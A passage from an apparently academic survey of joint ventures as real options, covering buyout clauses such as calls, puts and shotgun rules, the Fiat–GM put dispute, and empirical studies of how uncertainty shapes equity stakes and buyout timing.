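A joint venture can also help when the seller of an asset knows much more about it than the buyer. Suppose the chemical company claims that its process makes battery cells far more cheaply than anyone else's. The carmaker can't check this from outside and is afraid of paying too much. Even if the claim is true, the process may be useless to the carmaker unless the chemical company's engineers spend months training the carmaker's staff, and the carmaker couldn't easily tell whether they were trying.

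An outright purchase handles both problems badly, because a seller that has already been paid has little reason to teach the process well. Chi and McGuire propose a venture in which the seller starts with a large share and the buyer holds a call option on that share. The buyer invests little at first and can decline to buy the rest if the process disappoints. Until the buyer exercises the call, the seller earns its return mainly from the venture's profits, so it has a reason to make the process work and teach it properly.

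The weakness is that the buyer might learn the process and then leave, or refuse to pay the agreed price. A buyer that leaves can't take a factory with it, so the arrangement is safer for physical assets and for knowledge that patents or contracts protect well.

From this, Chi and McGuire predict who will hold the call when a multinational brings technology to a local firm. If the law protects the technology well, the local firm is more likely to hold it, because the venture can then serve as a gradual sale. If protection is weak, the multinational is more likely to hold it, so that it can take full control before too much leaks out. They say they know of no good objective measure of legal protection, so a test might have to rely on managers' impressions.

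### Fixing the price at the start or bargaining later

The partners know least about the venture when they sign the contract, so that is a poor time to agree on a price. Chi and McGuire argue that partners who don't expect their bargaining positions to change should wait to agree on one until one of them wants to buy.

But learning can change their bargaining positions. Once the carmaker knows how to make cells, it can threaten to build its own plant if the chemical company asks too much. The chemical company can foresee this, so it has a reason to insist on a price before it teaches the carmaker anything. Chi and McGuire therefore expect contracts to contain a fixed-price option when the venture's value is uncertain, the partners expect bargaining power to shift, and they differ in a way that makes the option more useful to one of them. They also expect such clauses to be more common when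 the product is new to the market or the partners have never worked together.

*Option to acquire or divest a joint venture* (Chi, 2000) models an option with a price fixed in the contract and one with a price negotiated later. The option's value and each partner's payoff depend on how the partners structure it, and having the option can affect how they set up the rest of the venture.

Chi and Seth (2009), in *A Dynamic Model of the Choice of Mode for Exploiting Complementary Capabilities*, focus on buyout prices negotiated later, because very few joint venture contracts contain an explicit option. Bargaining power then determines how the partners divide the gain from a buyout, but not how large the gain is.

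The model assumes that each partner knows what the venture is worth to the other, so they never miss a sale that would benefit both. Real partners may hide their valuations and fail to agree. A price fixed in advance avoids some of that bargaining, but it may turn out to be far from what the venture is worth, and then one partner will want to renegotiate.

### Learning that changes the best form of ownership

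In the 1996 model, differences in valuation simply appear in the second stage, whereas in Chi and Seth's model they result from learning. Each partner's ability to earn money from the venture can rise or fall at random from year to year, and how fast it is likely to grow depends partly on the ownership structure. The multinational's share can range from zero, where it licenses its technology to the local firm, to 100%, where it acquires the local firm's relevant assets. The partners can change the structure once during a three-year period.

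The best structure for learning depends on what each partner has to teach. A licence is enough for technology that the multinational can write down. When it has to teach its know-how in person, it has more reason to make the effort if it owns part of the venture. If it owns the whole venture, though, it may send its own managers to run the business, and the local staff may learn very little.

Chi and Seth simulated several combinations of these conditions. In one, each partner learned best when it owned the whole business, which made a joint venture the least valuable arrangement if neither could buy the other out later. It became the most valuable when they had that option and bargaining and changing ownership cost nothing. Both partners could learn quickly and nobody knew which would become better at running the business, so it was worth starting together and letting the more capable one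 buy the other out.

In other simulations, one partner learned faster but had trouble buying or licensing the other's knowledge. Without the option, the best arrangement gave the faster learner 80% and the slower one 20%, which was enough to encourage the slower partner to share what it knew. With the option, the best split was more equal. Chi and Seth explain that the faster learner will probably buy the slower partner's share later, and the option to do so is worth more if that share is larger at the start.

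These results come from a simulation, not from observations of firms. Chi and Seth tried a wide range of values for the main variables and found no inconsistency, but the 80% figure comes from the learning curves they chose. The useful finding is that partners may sensibly start with an ownership structure that isn't the best for running the business, because it leaves them better placed to change the structure later. *Joint venture evolution* (Li, Dhanaraj and Shockley, 2008), which presents another model, likewise finds that a buyout by one partner becomes desirable when the partners differ in what they gain from the venture or how well they acquire knowledge. When they are alike in these respects, the venture tends to remain stable or dissolve.

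### When the option to buy destroys value

The prospect of a buyout can also damage a venture while it is still running. If the carmaker expects to negotiate over the chemical company's half in two years, it may try to depend less on its partner, and the chemical company may withhold knowledge to protect its position. Chi and Seth call this power jockeying and subtract its cost from the venture's profits. They assume the cost is highest when the partners own equal shares and grows as their abilities diverge.

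The divergence that makes a buyout valuable can therefore also make the years before it expensive. In the battery example with independent valuations, the chance of a buyout is worth $25 million to the partners together before discounting. If they spent $30 million preparing to bargain over it, they would be better off without the option. In the simulations, diverging abilities raised the value of a joint venture when the partners were only slightly inclined to jockey for power, and lowered it when they were strongly inclined to.

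Greater uncertainty about how the partners' abilities would grow had a mixed effect for the same reason. When bargaining was costly, rising uncertainty first reduced the value of a joint venture, then increased it once the gains from a possible buyout outweighed the cost of jockeying. The more costly the bargaining, the more uncertainty it took to reach that point. This gives only limited support to the claim that divergence is harmful, because Chi and Seth assumed the link between divergence and jockeying in their model. Data would be needed to show how large the cost of jockeying is in real ventures.

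The paper suggests several ways to reduce jockeying for power between the partners. They can agree at the start on a formula for dividing the gains from a buyout, so that neither can improve its share by manoeuvring. They can exchange staff so that both learn at a similar pace, or each can keep control of the work that depends on its own secrets. If none of this is enough, they can share ownership and in effect give up the option to buy each other out, by making a buyout so expensive that neither has any reason to prepare for one. In the simulations, this worked best when both partners learned quickly and had knowledge that was hard to transfer, but were also strongly inclined to jockey for power.

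## Contract terms for buying out a partner or leaving

Partners can write the terms of a buyout into their contract or leave them to later bargaining. Without a buyout clause, the carmaker in the battery venture has only an implicit option, meaning it is well placed to buy but can't make its partner sell. An explicit option is a clause that lets one partner force a sale, either at a stated price or at one set by an agreed method.

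Chi and Seth consider explicit options rare. Tong and Li (2013) found that the right to buy out the other partner in an international venture, a call option, tends to go to the partner whose business complements the venture more and that has more experience of such ventures. They also found that firms treat the call and a larger initial stake as substitutes, which fits Chi and McGuire's prediction that a partner with a fixed-price call will bargain for a smaller share. Their study followed Tong's earlier article with Jeffrey Reuer, *Real Options in International Joint Ventures* (2005).

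### Calls and puts

The contract usually limits a call or put to certain dates. The price can be fixed in advance or set by a formula or a valuation, and each method can be abused in a different way.

A fixed price weakens the partners' incentive to look after the venture. A partner that has granted a call has less reason to invest, because the holder will keep any gain above the price. A partner that holds a put can take large risks with the business, because it can sell at the same price if they go badly.

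A partner can manipulate a formula that sets the buyout price. Suppose the carmaker may buy the chemical company's half of the venture for five times that half's share of the previous year's profit. If the carmaker is also the venture's main customer, it can postpone enough orders to reduce that share by $2 million, and so pay $10 million less.

A contract can also give one partner a call and the other a put, as ABB and Westinghouse's contract did. Kogut doesn't give the exercise prices in Chief Executive, but a simple example shows why he expected Westinghouse to leave. Suppose both options have an exercise price of $50 million and can be exercised only on the same set date. If Westinghouse's stake is then worth $70 million, ABB buys it, and if the stake is worth $30 million, Westinghouse sells it to ABB. ABB gets the stake for $50 million either way, so the two options together amount to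 a delayed sale. The outcome is open only if the prices differ. If ABB could buy at $60 million and Westinghouse could sell at $40 million, neither would act if the stake was worth between $40 million and $60 million.

### Selling to an outsider

A partner may prefer to sell its share to an outside company. A right of first refusal lets the other partner buy the share on the terms the outside company has offered. The outside company therefore sets the price, and the right applies only once a partner wants to sell.

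A drawback of the right of first refusal is that it discourages outsiders from bidding. An outsider has to spend money investigating the venture, while the remaining partner already knows the business and will match a low offer but let the outsider overpay. With few other bidders, the partner may get the share cheaply. The seller can also cheat by asking a friendly company to make an inflated offer that it never intends to carry out.

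A right of first offer requires a partner that wants to sell to talk to the other partner before approaching anyone else. The carmakers Fiat and General Motors (GM) included one in the *Master Agreement* (2000) that set up their alliance. If Fiat wanted to sell its car business, it first had to name a price to GM, which had 20 business days to accept or make a lower offer. If they couldn't agree, Fiat had 180 days to sign a sale with someone else, but it couldn't accept less than GM's best rejected offer. Without this minimum, Fiat could have asked GM for an unreasonably high price and then sold cheaply to one of GM's rivals.

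The agreement gave GM a stronger right if Fiat chose to sell shares to the public. GM could wait until the underwriters had set the price, and then buy the whole offering at that price. A company buying Fiat's shares could make GM sell its minority stake at the same price per share, which prevents a minority partner from blocking a sale. GM could also insist on being included in the sale, which prevents a minority partner from being left with a new partner it didn't choose.

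### Independent valuation

The partners can instead let outside experts set the price. They may still try to influence the result by choosing a friendly valuer or controlling the information the valuer sees. They can also argue about the assumptions, such as whether a minority stake is worth less per share because it carries no control.

Fiat and GM tried to limit this with sealed estimates. If they couldn't agree on a price within ten business days, each would choose an investment bank from an agreed list, and together they would choose two more. The four banks would work separately and submit their estimates in sealed envelopes. The companies would first open the estimates from the two banks they had chosen individually. If these differed by no more than 15% of the higher one, the price would be their average. Otherwise, the companies would open the other two, discard whichever of the first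 two estimates was further from the average of the second two, and set the price at the average of the remaining three.

This makes it risky for a bank to exaggerate. Suppose the partners in the battery venture use the same procedure to price the chemical company's half. The carmaker's bank says $60 million, the chemical company's bank says $100 million, and the two jointly chosen banks say $70 million and $80 million. The $100 million estimate is further from the jointly chosen banks' average of $75 million, so it is dropped, and the price is the average of the other three, $70 million. If the chemical company's bank had said $85 million, the carmaker's estimate would have been dropped instead, and the price would have been about $78 million.

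But even honest banks can only estimate what the share would sell for in the market. They can't observe what it is worth to each partner, which depends on that partner's plans, so they may set a price at which the partner who values the venture less ends up owning it.

### When one partner names the price

Under a "shotgun" clause, one partner names a price and the other chooses whether to buy or sell at that price, much as one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. The price draws on what the partners themselves know, so they don't need a valuer. They can use the clause whenever the contract allows them to end the venture.

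The clause is easy to abuse if one partner is short of money. Suppose the chemical company values half the battery venture at $75 million but can raise only $40 million. If the carmaker knows this, it can name a price of $41 million for a half share, and the chemical company has to sell.

Even if both partners have plenty of money, the rule can give the venture to the wrong one. Minehart and Neeman (1999), in *Termination and Coordination in Partnerships*, study partners who each know what the venture is worth to themselves but not what it is worth to the other. If the other partner's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to c, the best price to name for the whole venture is

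p = ½(v + θc)

Here v is what the venture is worth to the partner naming the price, and θ is that partner's share. The price can't usefully go above c, because the other partner would never buy at a higher price.

Suppose the carmaker owns half the venture, values the whole at $150 million, and knows only that the chemical company's valuation is between zero and $200 million. Naming its true valuation would give it $75 million whether it bought or sold. The formula gives a price of $125 million instead. At that price, the carmaker will probably be the buyer, and its average payoff rises to about $78 million. But if the chemical company values the venture at $140 million, it buys at $125 million, and the partners together lose $10 million because the carmaker would have made better use of the business.

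Alternatively, both partners can submit bids, and the higher bidder buys the other's share at the price it bid. In the model, the partner that values the venture more always wins if the partners' valuations come from the same range. But if one partner is likely to value the venture more, it will bid further below its valuation than the other does, and may lose to a partner that values the venture less.

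### Cooperation before the break-up

The rule for ending a venture also affects how the partners behave while it is running. In Minehart and Neeman's example, a small research firm in a venture with a large pharmaceutical company can either work towards a drug that suits its partner or steer the project towards something it could use itself. The first choice creates more total value, but the research firm will make it only if it expects to receive enough of that value when the venture ends.

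This creates a conflict over ownership. The pharmaceutical company will probably end up with the drug, so the break-up goes more smoothly if it owns most of the venture from the start, because it then has less left to buy. But the research firm may need a larger share to make cooperation worthwhile. In one example, if the two cooperate, the pharmaceutical company's valuation ranges from 0 to 2 and the research firm's from 0 to 1. A shotgun break-up then works best if the pharmaceutical company owns 75% and the research firm 25%, but the research firm needs more than 25% to cooperate if it is too tempted by its own project.

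With the best choice of shares in this example, the shotgun rule gives the partners at least 96.5% of the highest possible joint profit, provided the research firm names the price. That firm can name a high price and collect part of the drug's value to the pharmaceutical company. Competing bids do slightly better when cooperation is easy to secure. But when the research firm's own project is tempting enough, no division of shares makes it cooperate under competing bids, and the partners get at most 87% of the highest joint profit. A research firm that bids high to raise the price in that system may end up having to buy the venture itself.

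Minehart and Neeman find contracts that work perfectly in some cases, for instance when one partner is likely to value the venture much more than the other. The payments in those contracts depend on the range of valuations each partner might have, with and without cooperation. Partners would have to know these ranges when they signed, which seems unrealistic for a new technology. The simple rules don't require this information, but their high scores depend on well-chosen shares and on valuations spread evenly over their ranges. The model also doesn't limit what a partner can pay.

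### Fiat's right to sell to General Motors

In the 2000 alliance, GM paid $2.4 billion for 20% of Fiat's car business, Fiat Auto, and Fiat spent the same amount on GM shares. They formed joint ventures to make engines and transmissions and to buy parts, but still competed in selling cars. Fiat also received a put option, the right to sell GM the other 80% of Fiat Auto, which it could use from three and a half to nine years after the deal closed.

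The put gave Fiat much control over the timing. Fiat could ask for a valuation twice and then had ten business days to decide whether to sell at the resulting price. If it chose to sell, GM had to buy but could pay in its own shares. GM also had to sell some of its other businesses, within certain limits, if competition authorities required it.

According to Just Auto's *Why is General Motors reluctant to take over Fiat Auto?*, GM made the deal to block a $12 billion cash offer for Fiat Auto from DaimlerChrysler. Ionici, Small and Kramer, in *Applying Real Options Analysis to Value the GM-Fiat Strategic Joint Venture*, cite press reports that GM's executives thought Fiat would never want to sell its main carmaker. If so, they may have thought they were giving up little by granting the put.

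Fiat then ran into financial trouble. It sold 51% of a consumer finance company to four banks and put new capital into Fiat Auto, which reduced GM's stake from 20% to 10%. GM claimed in a regulatory filing that these steps broke the agreement and allowed it to cancel the put, as Just Auto reported. Fiat denied this. The agreement allowed Fiat Auto's parent company to issue new shares without GM's consent if existing shareholders had the first right to buy them, so GM could not be sure of winning in court. The companies postponed the put by a year, to January 2005, and Autosport reported that they agreed not to start legal proceedings in the meantime.

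In February 2005, GM paid €1.55 billion, or about $2 billion, to end the agreement, according to General Motors' *Form 8-K* (2005), a filing with the American securities regulator. GM also gave back its 10% stake. The payment covered the cancellation of the put, an interest in diesel engine assets and rights to the technology. Euromoney's *GM capitulates in Fiat struggle* reports that GM attributed about a third of the payment to technology rights. On that account, ending the agreement cost GM roughly €1 billion, plus the value of the returned stake.

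Ionici and colleagues value Fiat's put option at about $3 billion in 2000, but they assume that Fiat could sell its 80% stake for a fixed $9.6 billion. Under the actual contract, the price would have fallen with the value of the business, and a put whose exercise price always equals the market value pays nothing. The $3 billion is therefore the value of a more generous option than the one Fiat held.

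The put guaranteed Fiat a buyer, but GM didn't want to buy at any likely price. Ionici and colleagues report that GM would have taken on $5.3 billion in debt as well as pension obligations. A fair price for the shares could reflect these liabilities, but if the business was worth less than nothing to GM, even a price of zero would have been too high. Fiat also had reasons to avoid a sale. According to Euromoney, a harsh restructuring under GM could have hurt Fiat and its suppliers. Both companies could therefore do better with a payment than with a sale, and Fiat made money from the put without exercising it.

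GM's chairman, Rick Wagoner, who had helped to negotiate the alliance, said that it had still brought GM a favourable return overall. Mike Ward, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, called granting the put an error of judgement. The payment alone doesn't settle whether it was a mistake, because GM had also kept Fiat Auto away from DaimlerChrysler and saved money through the joint ventures. But GM was a carmaker too, so the same slump could make Fiat want to sell and leave GM less able to buy. By early 2005, GM expected its own car business to break even at best that year.

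## How uncertainty affects the size of the stake and the timing of a buyout

Few joint venture contracts contain a call or a put, so researchers usually look for the option in observable decisions about how large a stake a firm takes at the start and when it buys the rest. Option theory links both decisions to uncertainty, but its predictions depend on whether the uncertainty is exogenous, like future demand for batteries, or endogenous, like whether the partners' engineers can work together.

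### Uncertainty that time resolves

Suppose the carmaker can buy the chemical company's half of the battery venture for $50 million, either today or in a year. The half will earn its owner $6 million during the year and then be worth $60 million on average. At a discount rate of 10%, it is worth $60 million today, so buying now gains the carmaker $10 million.

If demand will make the half worth either $90 million or $30 million in a year, with equal odds, the carmaker should wait. It gives up the $6 million but buys only if the half is worth $90 million, for an average gain of $20 million, which is worth $18.2 million today. If the two possible values are $65 million and $55 million, the carmaker would buy in both cases. Waiting is then worth only $9.1 million today, so it should buy now. Exogenous uncertainty therefore delays a buyout, and partners should buy more often once the uncertainty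 falls, provided the venture still looks valuable.

The same uncertainty favours a small first stake for a partner with a fixed-price call. In the earlier example of a $100 million venture that could end up worth $150 million or $50 million, every extra tenth the carmaker owned from the start reduced its net value by $3.2 million. If the possible values were $120 million and $80 million, the reduction would be only $1.8 million.

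### Uncertainty that only action resolves

If the carmaker is unsure whether its own engineers can run the process, it learns nothing by waiting. A year later it faces the same choice and has lost a year's profit.

Starting a project can make sense even when the whole project looks like a bad investment. Li and colleagues cite a model by Roberts and Weitzman in which a firm learns about a project by working on it and can stop before finishing. Suppose a $10 million trial will show whether a $100 million plant would be worth $140 million or $40 million, with equal odds. A firm that commits to both the trial and the plant at the outset loses $20 million on average, while a firm that runs the trial first and builds only if the plant would be worth $140 million gains $10 million on average.

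This argument favours an early first step, but that step needn't be a buyout. Folta and Ferrier (1999), in *The Effect of National Culture on Partner Buyouts in Cross-Border Biotechnology Alliances*, argue that the timing of a buyout depends on whether a firm learns faster as a partner or as an owner. If the carmaker can learn what it needs while sharing the venture, it has no reason to hurry. If the chemical company's know-how is hard to pass on between separate firms, the carmaker may have to buy to learn it, and the extra learning is like a dividend that the carmaker misses by waiting.

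A partner can also lead a firm to make its first investment earlier. *Joint venture buy-outs under uncertainty* (2011) models a foreign firm that can't change its share after it invests. The foreign firm chooses a joint venture if the local firm greatly reduces its uncertainty about demand, and then enters the market earlier than it would alone. Endogenous uncertainty can therefore lead to an early stake, an early buyout or a long period of joint learning, so its effect is harder to test than that of exogenous uncertainty.

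### Partial stakes and acquisitions in biotechnology

Biotechnology is a good industry for studying these effects because established drug and chemical companies often buy minority stakes in small research firms long before anyone knows what the research is worth. These stakes are in the partner itself rather than in a joint venture, but they give the company a similar choice between buying more, holding and selling.

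In *Governance and Uncertainty*, Folta (1998) compared acquisitions with minority stakes and joint ventures across 402 biotechnology deals and found that firms preferred shared equity when the technology was more uncertain. Transaction-cost theory, which explains what firms own by how hard it is to write and enforce contracts, suggests the opposite. Research is especially hard to specify in a contract, so on this theory a firm has good reason to own it outright. Folta concluded that the disadvantages of committing to an uncertain technology may outweigh the benefits of control.

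Folta's doctoral thesis, *Innovation through quasi-integration*, reached a similar result with 451 deals from 1984 to 1992. It estimated how various factors changed the probability that a firm would choose a minority stake, a joint venture or an acquisition. Factors that should make an option more valuable were associated with minority stakes and joint ventures, but the transaction-cost factors generally didn't have the expected effects. This may be a weakness of transaction-cost theory, or the variables may have measured the need for control badly. In the second case, the comparison didn't fully separate the value of waiting from the value of control.

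Both samples also include only firms that made a deal. They leave out firms that invested nothing because they found the technology too uncertain, so the results concern the form of an investment, not whether uncertainty discourages investment altogether. Disagreement about price could produce the same pattern. When nobody knows what a research firm is worth, its owners and a possible buyer may find it easier to agree on a price for a tenth of the firm than for all of it.

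### Buying more when the field looks better

*Real options in equity partnerships* (Folta and Miller, 2002) examines the option more directly, because it studies later purchases by firms that already hold a stake. It applies an event-history model, the same family as Kogut's hazard model, to minority investments in biotechnology. Its main hypothesis was that firms commit more money when uncertainty about a valuable technology falls. Lower uncertainty alone is not enough, because a firm that becomes certain a technology is worthless has no reason to increase its stake.

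Li and colleagues found that firms bought more equity in a partner when its branch of biotechnology was less uncertain and when that branch had more potential for growth. This matches the prediction for exogenous uncertainty and agrees with Kogut's finding that unexpected market growth led to buyouts.

Research firms' need for money may explain part of the result. They have to raise it repeatedly, which is easier when investors think well of their field. An established partner may then buy more shares because the research firm is selling more of them, not because the partner was waiting for the right moment to exercise an option.

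### Why a rival can make an early purchase rational

A buyer who waits loses time and profit, and can also lose the whole opportunity if someone else buys first. *Entry Timing and Option Value* (Miller and Folta, 1999) lists the threat of a rival among the conditions that determine the best time to exercise a real option, along with current dividends and whether the firm shares the option with others.

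Suppose a drug company holds a small stake in a research firm and can buy the rest for $30 million, now or in a year. Owning the firm would give the drug company the right to build a factory next year for $100 million. The table shows the drug company's average gain from each choice, in millions of dollars of present value, at a discount rate of 10%.

| Possible values of the factory | Buy now | Wait, with no rival | Wait, with a rival certain to buy first |
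|---|---|---|---|
| 130 or 110 | −11.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 180 or 60 | 6.4 | 22.7 | 0 |

Without a rival, the drug company shouldn't buy the firm now, whether the factory's value is very uncertain or less so. If a rival is certain to buy the firm within the year, the drug company should buy now only in the more uncertain case, because greater uncertainty makes the right to build the factory more valuable and it won't be able to acquire that right later. If the rival might not buy, the drug company should still buy now in the more uncertain case when the chance of losing the firm exceeds about 72%.

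Folta and Miller predicted this reversal. To test it, they counted the other firms holding equity in the research firm, assuming that a company with many co-investors has a less exclusive option. Li and colleagues report that having more equity partners made further purchases less likely overall, but that this effect was weaker, or even reversed, when uncertainty was high.

The combined effect fits the prediction, though the number of partners is an imperfect measure of rivalry. More partners mean more possible rival buyers, but also more firms with a claim on the research, so the buyer gains less. Those competing claims could explain why firms with many partners attracted fewer purchases overall.

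The threat of a rival doesn't always justify hurrying, either. Li and colleagues describe an analysis by Smit and Trigeorgis in which a firm should wait if investing early wouldn't keep rivals out and would provoke an aggressive response, such as a price war.

### Full buyouts in 173 partnerships

Folta and Ferrier studied full buyouts by following 173 partnerships between American biotechnology firms and established companies from other industries, up to the end of 1995. About 84% of the partnerships were minority stakes and the rest were joint ventures. The established company bought out its partner in 23 cases. Another 39 partnerships dissolved, 21 ended in other ways and 90 were still running.

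They measured exogenous uncertainty by how much share prices in the same branch of biotechnology had fluctuated over the previous 26 weeks. Their estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in this uncertainty reduced the hazard of a buyout by 17% to 22%, depending on the model. The direction agrees with option theory, but the effect wasn't statistically significant.

This result isn't much evidence against the theory, because it rests on only 23 buyouts. By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of almost a half to a rise of about a quarter. The model also estimates a single average effect of uncertainty, but Folta and Miller expected falling uncertainty to matter mainly for valuable technologies. Averaging over promising and unpromising fields would tend to hide such an effect.

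Folta and Ferrier were more interested in endogenous uncertainty, and used national culture as a proxy for it. They reasoned that a company is less sure it can absorb a partner from a very different culture. They also expected companies from countries with high "power distance", where people readily accept unequal power, to learn better inside a hierarchy and so gain more by owning a partner, especially a culturally distant one.

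The combination of cultural distance and power distance was positively related to buyouts, as predicted. But the strongest of these results supports the theory less than it seems to. The theory expected power distance to raise buyouts among companies from outside the English-speaking countries, but in that model it had almost no effect on them. Among companies from English-speaking countries, each extra point of power distance lowered the buyout hazard by about 9%. That group contained 109 partnerships, 90 of them with American companies, so a few Irish, Australian and British cases may have had a large influence on the estimate.

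In an earlier draft of the 1999 paper, *International Expansion Through Sequential Investment*, Folta and Ferrier (1996) predicted that cultural distance would make buyouts less likely, because companies would need more time to learn about a distant partner before buying. The 1999 version emphasised what they could learn after buying. Both arguments are reasonable, but a theory that allows cultural distance to have either a positive or a negative effect on buyouts is difficult to refute.

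Another problem is deciding whose option to study. Folta and Ferrier assumed that the established company held the option to buy. This is plausible for a minority stake in a small research firm, but in the joint ventures, biotechnology firms and established companies each bought out the other side six times.

Iriyama tried to predict which partner would buy, using partnerships in the car-parts industry. Iriyama argued that the partner that understands the market better should buy after good news about the market and sell after bad news. The results supported this, since the foreign partner's experience affected how its share of the partnership changed when the local car market departed from its trend. A study that doesn't account for how well each partner understands the market may find little connection between market news and one partner's purchases, even if both partners treat their stakes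 as options.

### Foreign stakes in Chinese joint ventures

In a much larger study of joint ventures in China, Ilya Cuypers and Xavier Martin (2010) tested the claim that only exogenous uncertainty affects a foreign firm's initial stake in the way option theory predicts. Their broader earlier paper, *Joint Ventures and Real Options* (2007), examined where theories of learning, bargaining, transaction costs and incentives support option theory's predictions and where they contradict them.

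Cuypers and Martin studied 6,472 joint ventures between foreign and Chinese firms. The exogenous uncertainty came from exchange rates and local institutions, which a single investor can do little about. The endogenous uncertainty came from cultural distance, the range of activities in the venture and whether it developed products or processes. A foreign firm can investigate and manage these problems, so Cuypers and Martin did not expect the firm to hold back money because of them. The results supported both parts of the claim.

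The second part required evidence that an effect was absent or negligible, and Kogut's study of 92 ventures was weak on this point. Cuypers and Martin had far more data. In addition to noting the lack of a significant result, they calculated how likely their tests were to detect an effect and used Bayesian methods to estimate its probable size. Their main model allowed for similarities among investors from the same country.

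An average effect near zero can still hide two opposing reactions. One foreign firm may take a small stake in a venture with an unfamiliar partner to limit its losses, while another takes a large stake to gain control. *Culture distance and foreign equity ownership in international joint ventures* (2010) found evidence of the second reaction. In 941 ventures in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Tianjin, foreign firms took larger stakes when their home culture was more distant from China's.

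That sample is smaller, and the ordinary regression run on it may overstate how much information it contains. Cultural distance is the same for every investor from a given country, so a hundred Japanese ventures don't provide a hundred independent observations of it. Cuypers and Martin's result is therefore more convincing on this point, but it doesn't rule out a desire for control in particular ventures.

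*The Differential Effects of Exogenous and Endogenous Uncertainty* appears to contradict them more directly. It concludes from a mathematical model that a joint venture has option value only if some uncertainty is endogenous, meaning that the two partners' abilities may diverge unpredictably. In the model, market uncertainty that affects both partners equally adds no more value to a joint venture than to a business that either partner owns alone.

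This is close to Chi and McGuire's result that partners gain jointly from a buyout option only if their valuations may differ. But it concerns a different question from the Chinese study. A shared market risk may give the partners no reason to prefer a joint venture, yet still affect how much money one of them invests once they have decided to form it. The two conclusions are compatible if uncertainty about the partners makes the venture worth forming and uncertainty about the market keeps the first stake small.

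### Why a small stake doesn't reveal the motive

Most of these studies observe what firms did and infer that they valued an option. According to *25 Years of Real Option Empirical Research in Management*, management researchers usually study the factors that should raise an option's value, such as uncertainty, without calculating that value. This isn't enough to show that firms valued an option, because there are several reasons other than wanting to buy later for taking a small stake in an uncertain venture.

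Risk sharing is the most obvious alternative explanation for why firms take smaller stakes when uncertainty is high. A firm that can afford to lose $20 million but not $50 million will take a smaller share of a risky venture even if it never intends to buy the rest. Greater uncertainty will reduce its preferred share further, as option theory also predicts.

Firms also differ in how much they can pay and what they contribute. *Equity Ownership in International Joint Ventures* (2002) examined 8,078 ventures in China and found larger foreign shares when the investor came from a country with a strong currency, cheap borrowing and strong exports. *Capital or Knowhow*, by Bai, Lu and Tao, assumes that the division of equity reflects whether the multinational contributes mainly money or mainly knowledge. On either account, a small stake may result from a small contribution.

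The law can limit the choice as well. When China began to admit foreign investment after 1979, it prohibited almost every form except the joint venture. A foreign firm might therefore have accepted a partner only because it had to. If it bought the partner out after China relaxed the rules, the purchase would look like the exercise of an option, even though the firm had wanted full ownership from the start.

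Such rules can also bias the measured effect of uncertainty. Cuypers and Martin measured institutional uncertainty partly by location, distinguishing places such as the special economic zones from the rest of China. Those zones offered investors a more stable environment, but they also gave foreign firms more freedom. If foreign stakes were larger there, either difference could explain it.

Following the same firm over time helps to separate these motives, because good news gives a firm holding an option a reason to buy more but gives no particular reason to a firm that only wants to share risk. *Ownership Increase in International Joint Ventures* (2016) takes this approach with South Korean firms' foreign affiliates, though it also considers firms that raise their stakes to gain flexibility across countries. The most direct evidence would be a firm that took a small first stake in an uncertain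 market, gave something up for the right to buy more, and then bought more after the market improved. Even then, a researcher would need to check that the law had allowed the firm to buy a larger stake at the start.

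## Whether firms gain from these options, and why exit is often delayed

Firms that choose their stakes and time their buyouts as option theory predicts may still not profit. They might pay too much for the option or fail to use it when they should. If joint ventures work well as options, firms that hold them should have more to gain from future growth and less to lose when business goes badly. Researchers have tested these two effects separately.

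### How much of a firm's value comes from growth options

Tong, Reuer and Peng (2008), in *International Joint Ventures and the Value of Growth Options*, used Myers's division of a firm's value into existing assets and opportunities to invest later. They estimated the value of the opportunities, which nobody can observe directly, by subtracting an estimate of the existing assets' value from the firm's market value.

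Their estimate uses economic value added (EVA), which is a firm's operating profit after tax minus a charge for all the capital it uses, including the shareholders' money. They valued the existing assets as the capital invested (CI) plus the present value of this year's EVA, assuming that it continues unchanged for ever. Whatever remains of the firm's market value V counts as growth options, which they expressed as a share of the total:

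growth option value = (V − CI − present value of current EVA) / V

Suppose a firm with a market value of $10 billion has invested $4 billion, earns $600 million a year and has a 10% cost of capital. The charge for capital is $400 million a year, which leaves an EVA of $200 million. At 10%, $200 million a year forever is worth $2 billion. Adding this to the $4 billion invested gives a value of $6 billion for the existing assets. The growth options make up the other $4 billion, or 40% of the firm's value.

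Tong and his co-authors applied this measure to 293 large American manufacturers between 1989 and 2000. Growth options made up 43% of the average firm's value, with industry figures ranging from 12% in stone, clay and glass to 54% in electrical equipment. They then counted the ventures each firm had formed over a five-year window and compared the same firm across different years. They allowed for factors including the firm's research spending, its debt and the growth options of other firms in its industry. The table gives the estimated change in growth option value for each extra international joint venture.

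| Type of international venture | Change, in percentage points | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.48 | Yes |
| Firm owns less than half | 1.58 | Yes |
| Firm owns half or more | 0.02 | No |
| Outside the firm's main business | 0.89 | Yes |
| In the firm's main business | −0.09 | No |
| In a developed economy | 1.30 | Yes |
| In an emerging economy | 0.19 | No |

For the $10 billion firm in the example, one more minority venture would be associated with about $158 million more in growth options. The difference between minority and other stakes fits the earlier argument that a small first stake suits a partner that may buy the rest.

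The result for emerging economies surprised Tong and colleagues, who had expected ventures there to add the most because those markets are more uncertain. When they divided the ventures into finer categories, they found that minority ventures and ventures outside the firm's main business did contribute in emerging economies, though less than in developed ones. They suggest that ventures in emerging economies may cost so much to run, and need so much further investment, that a firm can lose more than its initial investment. The rush of foreign investors may also have driven up the price of expanding.

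A rise in the measure doesn't necessarily mean that the firm has gained, because the measure is a share of the firm's value and can rise when that value does not. If the firm in the example earned only $500 million in a bad year, but its market value stayed at $10 billion because investors expected it to recover, its growth options would appear to rise from 40% to 50% of its value. The measure also treats all expected growth as optional, including growth from projects the firm has already committed to.

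Causation may also run the other way, with firms that have good prospects forming more joint ventures. To check this, the study used firm size to predict how many ventures a firm would form, and then tested whether the predicted number was related to growth option value. This test is valid only if size affects growth option value solely through joint ventures. But the study's main models include size as a separate influence, on the grounds that larger firms may have more money to spend on growth.

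Minority stakes below 25% contributed no more than those between 25% and 50%, which fits the theory poorly because the smallest stakes leave the most to buy later. This may just reflect a lack of data, as the average firm had formed less than one minority venture in the five-year window.

### Whether ventures limit losses

The usual measures of risk count unexpectedly good results as well as bad ones, so they are a poor test of an option, which should limit its holder's losses without limiting the gains. Reuer and Leiblein (2000), in *Downside risk implications of multinationality and international joint ventures*, therefore measured only downside risk, the risk that a firm falls short of a target. Their targets included the previous year's earnings, the industry average and breaking even.

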